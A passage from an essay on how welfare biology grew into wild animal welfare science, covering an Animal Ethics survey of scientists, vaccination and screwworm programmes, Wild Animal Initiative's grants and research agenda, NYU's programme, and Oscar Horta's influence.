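Animal Ethics posted the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. A reader commented that the response rate felt like evidence of a lack of interest, and Animal Ethics largely agreed. It had planned to send at most 2,500 emails but sent almost 4,000, and it knew that other surveys of scientists got much higher response rates. The reader had found one in which 190 of 231 departments replied.

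The reader also wondered whether Animal Ethics had considered asking scholars to collaborate on the research. It had, but feared that the question would distort the results. This seems a missed opportunity, because scholars can agree that a project would be useful without committing to anything, and even a few offers to work on one would have given the field some of the researchers it lacked.

Scholars and students both named funding most often as an obstacle. Moral objections were less common. Concerns about intervening in nature made up 10% of the obstacles that scholars named for the weather project, 6% for vaccination and 1% for the urban project. One scholar said that animal welfare would not justify a study in a biology department, but that the same work, presented as ecology and evolution, "would be strongly supported all around". Wilcox's advice to be covert may therefore be right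 for a biologist applying to a department, even if it is wrong for a charity seeking donors.

Animal Ethics recommended urban research as one of the fastest ways to bring ecology and animal welfare science together. It thought weather research might do more to change people's minds about helping wild animals, because more people object to it.

The survey also weakened the case for concentrating on the young. Students gave much the same answers as their professors and were slightly less enthusiastic about the weather project. Animal Ethics found no sign that attitudes in biology were changing by themselves. Young researchers may still be worth focusing on, since many have not yet chosen a subject, but someone has to persuade them first.

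### Grants and teaching

In the same forum exchange, Animal Ethics said it was funding welfare biology research in Canada, New Zealand and Spain. It already knew of scholars who could do more, and described money as the main constraint. This is compatible with the poor response to the survey, because a charity that can afford only a few small projects needs just a few willing scientists, not the hundreds that a whole field needs.

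According to the survey report, academic research is very expensive, and raising concern among scientists and students might achieve more than paying for projects. Animal Ethics has done some of both, and Wild Animal Initiative also awards research grants. Animal Ethics has a video course on wild animal suffering, introduced in *In case it's useful*, and has compiled a library of scientific references for people interested in welfare biology. It has also promoted helping animals in wildfires as a "noncontroversial intervention", and Gutiérrez and de Miguel published a scientific review of wildfires in 2021. More recent outreach includes talks to students and a visit by Horta to China in 2025.

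### Vaccines and screwworms

In 2026 Horta and Murado-Carballo argued for practical work alongside research and teaching. They want governments and charities to expand programmes that already protect wild animals' health, and to do so for the animals' own sake. They think this could also speed up the research.

One of their examples is rabies. Aircraft drop baits containing an oral vaccine for wild animals to eat. According to Animal Ethics' *Vaccinating and healing sick animals*, vaccination had eradicated rabies from most of Europe by 2010 and has cleared it from large areas of North America. The baits do not have to reach every animal; in one part of Massachusetts, vaccinating 63% of the raccoons was enough. Rabies still kills around 60,000 people a year, and Horta and Murado-Carballo expect the number of animals it kills to be many times higher.

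Their other main example is the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the open wounds of warm-blooded animals. Hundreds of larvae hatch and eat the living flesh. People who have been infested describe excruciating pain, and between 20% and 80% of infested animals die. In the 1950s the United States began releasing huge numbers of sterile male flies. A female that mates with one lays eggs that do not hatch, so the population shrinks with each generation. The method eventually cleared the fly from the continent as far south as the Darién jungle, on the Panama–Colombia border. The program was meant to save livestock, but it also spared wild animals. A campaign called Screwworm Free Future now aims to clear the fly from the rest of the Americas.

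Horta and Murado-Carballo argue that the motive for helping wild animals affects which ones get help. Sarcoptic mange, a skin disease caused by burrowing mites, can be very painful and often kills. People seldom treat it in wild animals unless it threatens a population that conservationists want to save. A programme that prioritised the animals' welfare would choose which diseases to treat by how much suffering they cause.

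They give two reasons for not waiting until welfare biology is more advanced. First, people have run health programmes for decades and studied their effects, so there is already evidence to build on. Second, the field has so few people and so little money that it may grow too slowly without outside demand. Large programmes for wild animals could create demand for experts, as public concern about farm animals once did.

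The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that governments have fought screwworms since the 1950s and rabies in wildlife since the 1970s without producing a science of wild animal welfare. Officials could measure success by counting rabies cases or dead cattle, even if they didn't know how any wild animal felt. The laws on farm animals had a different effect because they required someone to assess welfare. Horta recognised the problem in 2019, when he wrote that vaccine research would not amount to welfare biology unless it also promoted assessments of welfare. A new campaign against screwworms would have to fund these assessments from the start. Researchers would need to find out, for instance, how long an infested deer suffers and how deer fare after the campaign saves them.

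They may not have to wait for a campaign in South America, because screwworms have returned to areas that had been free of them. In *Screwworm reemergence, illegal cattle movements, and emerging risks to wildlife*, Keatts, Guerra and colleagues (2026) identify illegal cattle movement as a key reason the fly has spread through Mesoamerica, and call for more sterile flies and closer monitoring of wildlife health. Vets already checking wild animals for infested wounds could also record signs of pain.

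## What Wild Animal Initiative, universities and scientists took up

Wild Animal Initiative provides most of the money for research on how to read such signs in wild animals. It funds academics and also employs its own researchers. It grew out of two small advocacy groups: Utility Farm, which Abraham Rowe founded in 2016, and Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which Persis Eskander founded in 2017. The groups announced a merger on 21 January 2019, but the history on Wild Animal Initiative's *Transparency* page describes something closer to a takeover, in which Utility Farm acquired the other group's funds and changed its own name, and the other group's remaining staff left.

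When it announced the merger, Wild Animal Initiative (2019) said that both groups had spent much of 2018 encouraging academics to establish welfare biology as a field. The new organisation also planned to look for ways to help animals in the near term, such as campaigning for more humane insecticides, but academic work quickly took priority. In April 2019 the departing executive director wrote in the notice of the vacancy that building academic communities would be critical to long-term success.

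Wild Animal Initiative's reasons were much like those of Animal Ethics. In *WAI is starting Phase 3 of field-building for wild animal welfare science* (2026), a staff member who has been there from the start also cites universities' laboratories and field sites.

### A change of name

In 2019 Wild Animal Initiative called the field it wanted to establish "welfare biology", and it still used the name in its 2021 appeal, *Help us make life better for all wild animals*. By May 2023, in *Core Concepts*, it was writing about wild animal welfare science. The idea of welfare had hardly changed, but the subject was narrower than Ng's, which also included farm animals. Wild animal welfare science covered free-living animals anywhere, including cities, and both natural and human-caused harms.

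Ecologists can tell from the newer name which animals the field is about. The name also associates the work with an established science and avoids the pessimism of "wild animal suffering".

Horta saw a risk in how the two organisations describe their work. In an online discussion, someone told him that including human-caused harms had been very helpful in getting academics to collaborate. He replied that this was to be expected, and that academics might agree even more readily if the field left out natural harms altogether. The older literature on "wild animal welfare" had mostly done so. He thought that natural harms need different research and remedies, and that learning about the damage humans do to animals doesn't lead people to worry about parasites or hunger. He was happy to combine the two subjects if that helped to get natural harms studied.

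### The research agenda

*The scope of wild animal welfare science* sets out what Wild Animal Initiative wants scientists to study, starting with what wild animals' lives are like. Researchers would find out what animals of each age die of, how crowding and parasites affect those still alive, and whether the average life in a given species is good or bad. They would also need to know how animals spend their days, because a constant small harm may matter as much as a rare severe one.

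The agenda next covers methods of measuring welfare, and then the effects of interventions, including those that people carry out for reasons other than welfare. The interventions include vaccination, contraception, bird feeders and the release of sterile insects. Wild Animal Initiative wants to know how such programmes affect other species as well as the animals they target, so a study of how rabies vaccination in foxes affects voles would fit the agenda.

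This covers nearly everything Horta and Animal Ethics had asked for, including disease, extreme weather and life in towns. But Horta believes that very bad lives are normal in nature, whereas Wild Animal Initiative treats the balance of good and bad as an open question for each species. It recommends measures of pleasure as well as distress. It reviews five existing scoring systems, most of them designed for farmed, laboratory or pet animals, and finds none ideal for the wild. Two of the five were designed to measure only suffering.

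### Tying a measurement to a feeling

Ecologists already have half of what they need to estimate how well a population fares. Luke Hecht of Wild Animal Initiative showed how to use it in a 2021 article in *Biological Reviews* on why age matters when quantifying wild animals' welfare. He proposed a quantity called welfare expectancy, by analogy with life expectancy. For each year of life, a researcher multiplies the share of newborns that reach it by the average welfare of those that do, then adds up the results:

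welfare expectancy = Σ l(x) × w(x),

where l(x) is the share that reaches year x and w(x) is their average welfare during it.

Take an invented species in which 30% of newborns reach a second year, 20% a third and 10% a fourth, and each of those later years is worth +1. If the first year is worth −1, welfare expectancy is

−1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.4.

If the first year is worth −0.5, the answer is +0.1, even though the survival figures are the same in both cases. Ecologists routinely collect survival figures, but hardly anyone has measured w(x) for a wild population, least of all for the very young, whose first weeks can determine the result.

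Physiological measurements might supply some of the missing numbers. Michaël Beaulieu, research manager at Wild Animal Initiative, reviewed them in the same journal in 2024. They can be compared across environments, and some cover a long period, which is useful when nobody can watch the animal. For instance, traces of stress hormones in droppings reflect more than the animal's state at the moment of collection.

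A stress response indicates how aroused an animal is more reliably than whether it feels good or bad. A stag with high cortisol may be fleeing a wolf or pursuing a mate. Wild Animal Initiative similarly warns in *Key terminology* that an animal in excellent health can still feel bad for a long time. Beaulieu recommended using several indicators together and checking physiological ones against other kinds of evidence.

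In April 2026 Simon Eckerström Liedholm published a review in the journal *Animal Welfare* of studies that had recorded injuries and deformities in wild fish. On average, 15% of the fish had them. He warned that the studies covered few species and populations and did not represent wild fish in general. Even a representative figure would not measure welfare, because an old scar may no longer hurt and other animals may eat a badly injured fish before a scientist can net it. He proposed recording injuries alongside other indicators of welfare.

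Researchers can test a welfare indicator by changing an animal's circumstances in a way that should make it feel better or worse, then checking whether the indicator changes too. Heather Browning proposed the step-by-step procedure that Wild Animal Initiative now wants its grantees to follow. Carl Soulsbury at the University of Lincoln is attempting something similar with insects on a $92,148 grant. He will measure fat reserves, movement and chemical signs of stress in cockroaches, crickets and carrion beetles, and compare the results with those of a cognitive bias test. In a typical cognitive bias test, an animal learns that one signal means food and another means something unpleasant, then meets a signal halfway between them. An animal in a bad state is more likely to treat the halfway signal as unpleasant. Soulsbury will then try the most practical measures on wild beetles.

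Even if Soulsbury's validation succeeds, it will show only that several measures agree with one another and respond to conditions that ought to be unpleasant. The measures could still agree if cockroaches felt nothing. Wild Animal Initiative leaves the question of which animals are sentient mostly to other scientists, and treats all vertebrates as sentient and insects as possibly so. Assuming sentience is a small step for a mammal, but the whole result depends on it for a mussel, which another new grant covers.

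### What the grants pay for

Wild Animal Initiative had awarded 84 research grants by September 2025, three years after setting up its grants programme. In its most recent rounds, it awarded $711,309 to 15 projects (*15 new grants awarded*, 2025) and $727,658 to another 13 (*13 new research grants awarded*, 2026).

The 13 came from 400 expressions of interest, while Animal Ethics' survey had drawn replies from only 111 scholars. The two numbers measure different things, and a scientist may apply because money for fieldwork is scarce, without caring much about animal welfare. Still, the scientists Animal Ethics interviewed had named money as the main barrier, and the 400 expressions of interest suggest they were right.

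The largest of the new grants, $180,000, went to Erin Wall at McGill University in Canada, who will study frogs in Panama. Infection and environmental stress may alter a frog's call. If Wall can work out how, a microphone in the forest could pick up signs of poor welfare without anyone catching a frog. In Australia, Dale Nimmo will fit bush rats with transmitters before foresters carry out a planned burn of the undergrowth, then compare them with rats in unburned forest. He wants to know which refuges and escape routes protect the rats from harm. Christina Kwapich will move colonies of Florida harvester ants out of the way of development by burying replica nests made of ice, and will track how the ants fare.

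Wild Animal Initiative has told researchers that it tends to favour projects on natural threats such as starvation and disease. The 2026 grants only partly fit that preference. Seven of the 13 projects concern animals in towns or in places that people disturb, burn or build on. Four mainly develop indicators for animals that welfare scientists have seldom studied, such as snails. The other two are Wall's project on frogs and a study of how fish cope with sudden changes in the saltiness of estuaries. Horta had worried about a drift away from natural harms, although research in towns can still address them. Caroline Rowley's study of coyotes, for example, will look for links between their howls and their health. Faria and Horta had also recommended starting in cities.

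Horta expected researchers to concentrate on vertebrates at first, but five of the 13 projects are about invertebrates, and these five receive 29% of the money.

According to *WAI is starting Phase 3*, most of the projects funded so far have not published results, and only a handful have built on earlier ones. In one case, a team developed a test of mood in young wild fish, and a later project is using machine learning to apply a similar test on a larger scale. Other applicants often could not learn from earlier grants because those projects had not published anything.

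The field's funding is precarious. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded the $3.5 million that made the grants programme possible, and it later covered about half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's main funder, the foundation Good Ventures, told it to stop supporting work on wild animals. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, committed to filling the gap until the end of 2026. Wild Animal Initiative expected to keep most of its staff but to cut research grants by between 50% and 80%. It still describes the field as almost fully dependent on Wild Animal Initiative's funding, so one donor's decision can affect nearly everyone in the field. Conservation biology, by contrast, had laws that required government agencies to use its science.

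### Universities and journals

New York University opened its Wild Animal Welfare Program in September 2022 under Becca Franks, who studies animal behaviour, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Its questions include how much good and bad experience wild animals have, according to Daily Nous' *Wild Animal Welfare Program Launches at NYU*. But much of its work is about how people affect animals. *Environmental science profs launch Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2022), in the student newspaper Washington Square News, described a plan to study the effects of development and climate change.

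The NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program is small, with a budget of around $200,000 a year. Open Philanthropy gave it a $200,000 "exit grant" in 2024 (*New York University Wild Animal Welfare Program*, 2024), and the Navigation Fund then began funding it too. The programme's urban laboratory studies birds that fly into windows, methods of rodent birth control, and nest-camera footage that might show how much of a bird's day is pleasant. When the programme advertised for a scientist to coordinate this research, it warned applicants that they would report to someone trained in philosophy and would need to work unusually independently. The warning reflected the shortage of biologists that Horta had described in 2018.

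The programme has also held yearly meetings. Its summit on 25 and 26 June 2026 covered welfare assessment, wildlife management and conservation. The call for participants also invited proposals on how to set priorities for the field and build it up, questions that researchers in an established science seldom need to discuss.

Other institutions have begun to take up welfare biology. Scotland's Rural College is using a grant from Wild Animal Initiative to develop a course module for students of both animal welfare and conservation. A group of grantees plans a research centre on the ecological side of the field, with part of the funding coming from their university. About a third of the 2025 conference of the UK's Animal Welfare Research Network was about wild animals, and the journal *Integrative & Comparative Biology* has invited Wild Animal Initiative's researchers to edit a special issue.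 The invitation and the university's funding are better evidence of outside interest than the course, which Wild Animal Initiative is paying for.

On the second day of the New York summit, *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* published "The emerging field of wild animal welfare science" by Vittoria Elliott and nine co-authors. They propose studying how wild animals experience their lives and how the environment affects those experiences, and they prioritize validating welfare indicators. Ecologists would contribute data they already have, and wildlife managers and conservationists could use the findings.

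Soryl had argued for a separate discipline, Browning had co-written the reply arguing that none was needed, and Beausoleil had come to wild animals through the harms that conservation programmes cause. They could write the paper together because they all want ecologists and welfare scientists to work on the same animals. "Emerging" seems the right word for a field that has willing authors and a shared programme but few results and almost no money from ordinary science funders.

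### Few animals helped so far

In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities interviewed leaders of five organisations: Wild Animal Initiative, Animal Ethics, the New York programme, Animal Charity Evaluators, and Welfare Footprint, which estimates how long animals spend in pain. Its *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare* (2024) found that the groups relied mainly on academic outreach and were cautious about controversial attempts to reduce natural harms. Most of their work so far had been on mammals and birds. Helping wild animals on a large scale would require valid measurements, the technology to act, and the consent of governments and others who could block action. The five groups were doing little work on technology or on persuading people outside universities.

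Rethink Priorities has since compiled a database of interventions that are available or nearly so. Wild Animal Initiative says that no intervention yet has both the evidence and the measuring tools needed for a proper field trial, so it is changing its grants so that each leads to the next. A team might begin with a pilot study of possible indicators, validate the best ones, and use them to find out what affects welfare in a particular ecosystem. From 2027, the team could apply to test an intervention. One current project already comes close to this. Its researchers are deworming some wild mice and will see whether they fare better than the rest.

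A reader of *WAI is starting Phase 3* objected that, after seven years and many millions of dollars, there should have been some change in how people manage wildlife, or at least an intervention ready to use. A former staff member replied that almost any large change, including the end of factory farming, would alter how people use land and so affect enormous numbers of wild animals, and that without research nobody can tell whether such a change does more good than harm. The former staff member was planning research that might make rodent contraception ready for wide use in five to eight years, and hoped to know within about three to five years whether preventing birds from hitting windows helps on balance.

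The reply explains why somemight fund this kind of research, but it does not fully answer the complaint about pace. Part of the delay comes from slow academic publishing, and part from a deliberate choice to fund many unrelated projects at the start, which attracted scientists but left little to build on. Adding welfare research to existing health programmes, as Horta and Murado-Carballo suggest, might be quicker, since governments already pay for the vaccines and the sterile flies. None of the 13 new grants does this, although the research agenda has room for it.

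### Horta's part in it

Horta's influence is easiest to trace through people. Soryl worked on Animal Ethics' history of three fields, then became lead author of the 2021 case for welfare biology and later co-wrote the 2026 paper. Another person who worked part-time on academic outreach at Animal Ethics later joined Wild Animal Initiative and wrote *WAI is starting Phase 3*. In March 2025 the NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program invited Horta to discuss with Browning whether wild lives are mostly good or bad. He argued that the answer is uncertain but that preventing suffering should come first.

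The evidence does not support crediting Horta with the whole field. Ng set out its questions in 1995, and Kirkwood and his colleagues wrote about assessing free-living animals in 1994. Beausoleil and Browning both started from animal welfare science, and Browning disputes Horta's view of nature. Wild Animal Initiative's predecessors were promoting welfare biology in 2018, the year of Horta's London talk, but the organisation's own history names only Rowe and Eskander as founders. Wild Animal Initiative also helped behind the scenes to set up the New York programme, according to Rethink Priorities. Horta did not co-write the 2026 paper, which has ten authors.

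Horta has, however, adopted the name "wild animal welfare science", which most of these people now use. It appears in the title of his 2026 article with Murado-Carballo on vaccines and screwworms, "The One Health Paradigm and Wild Animal Welfare Science".
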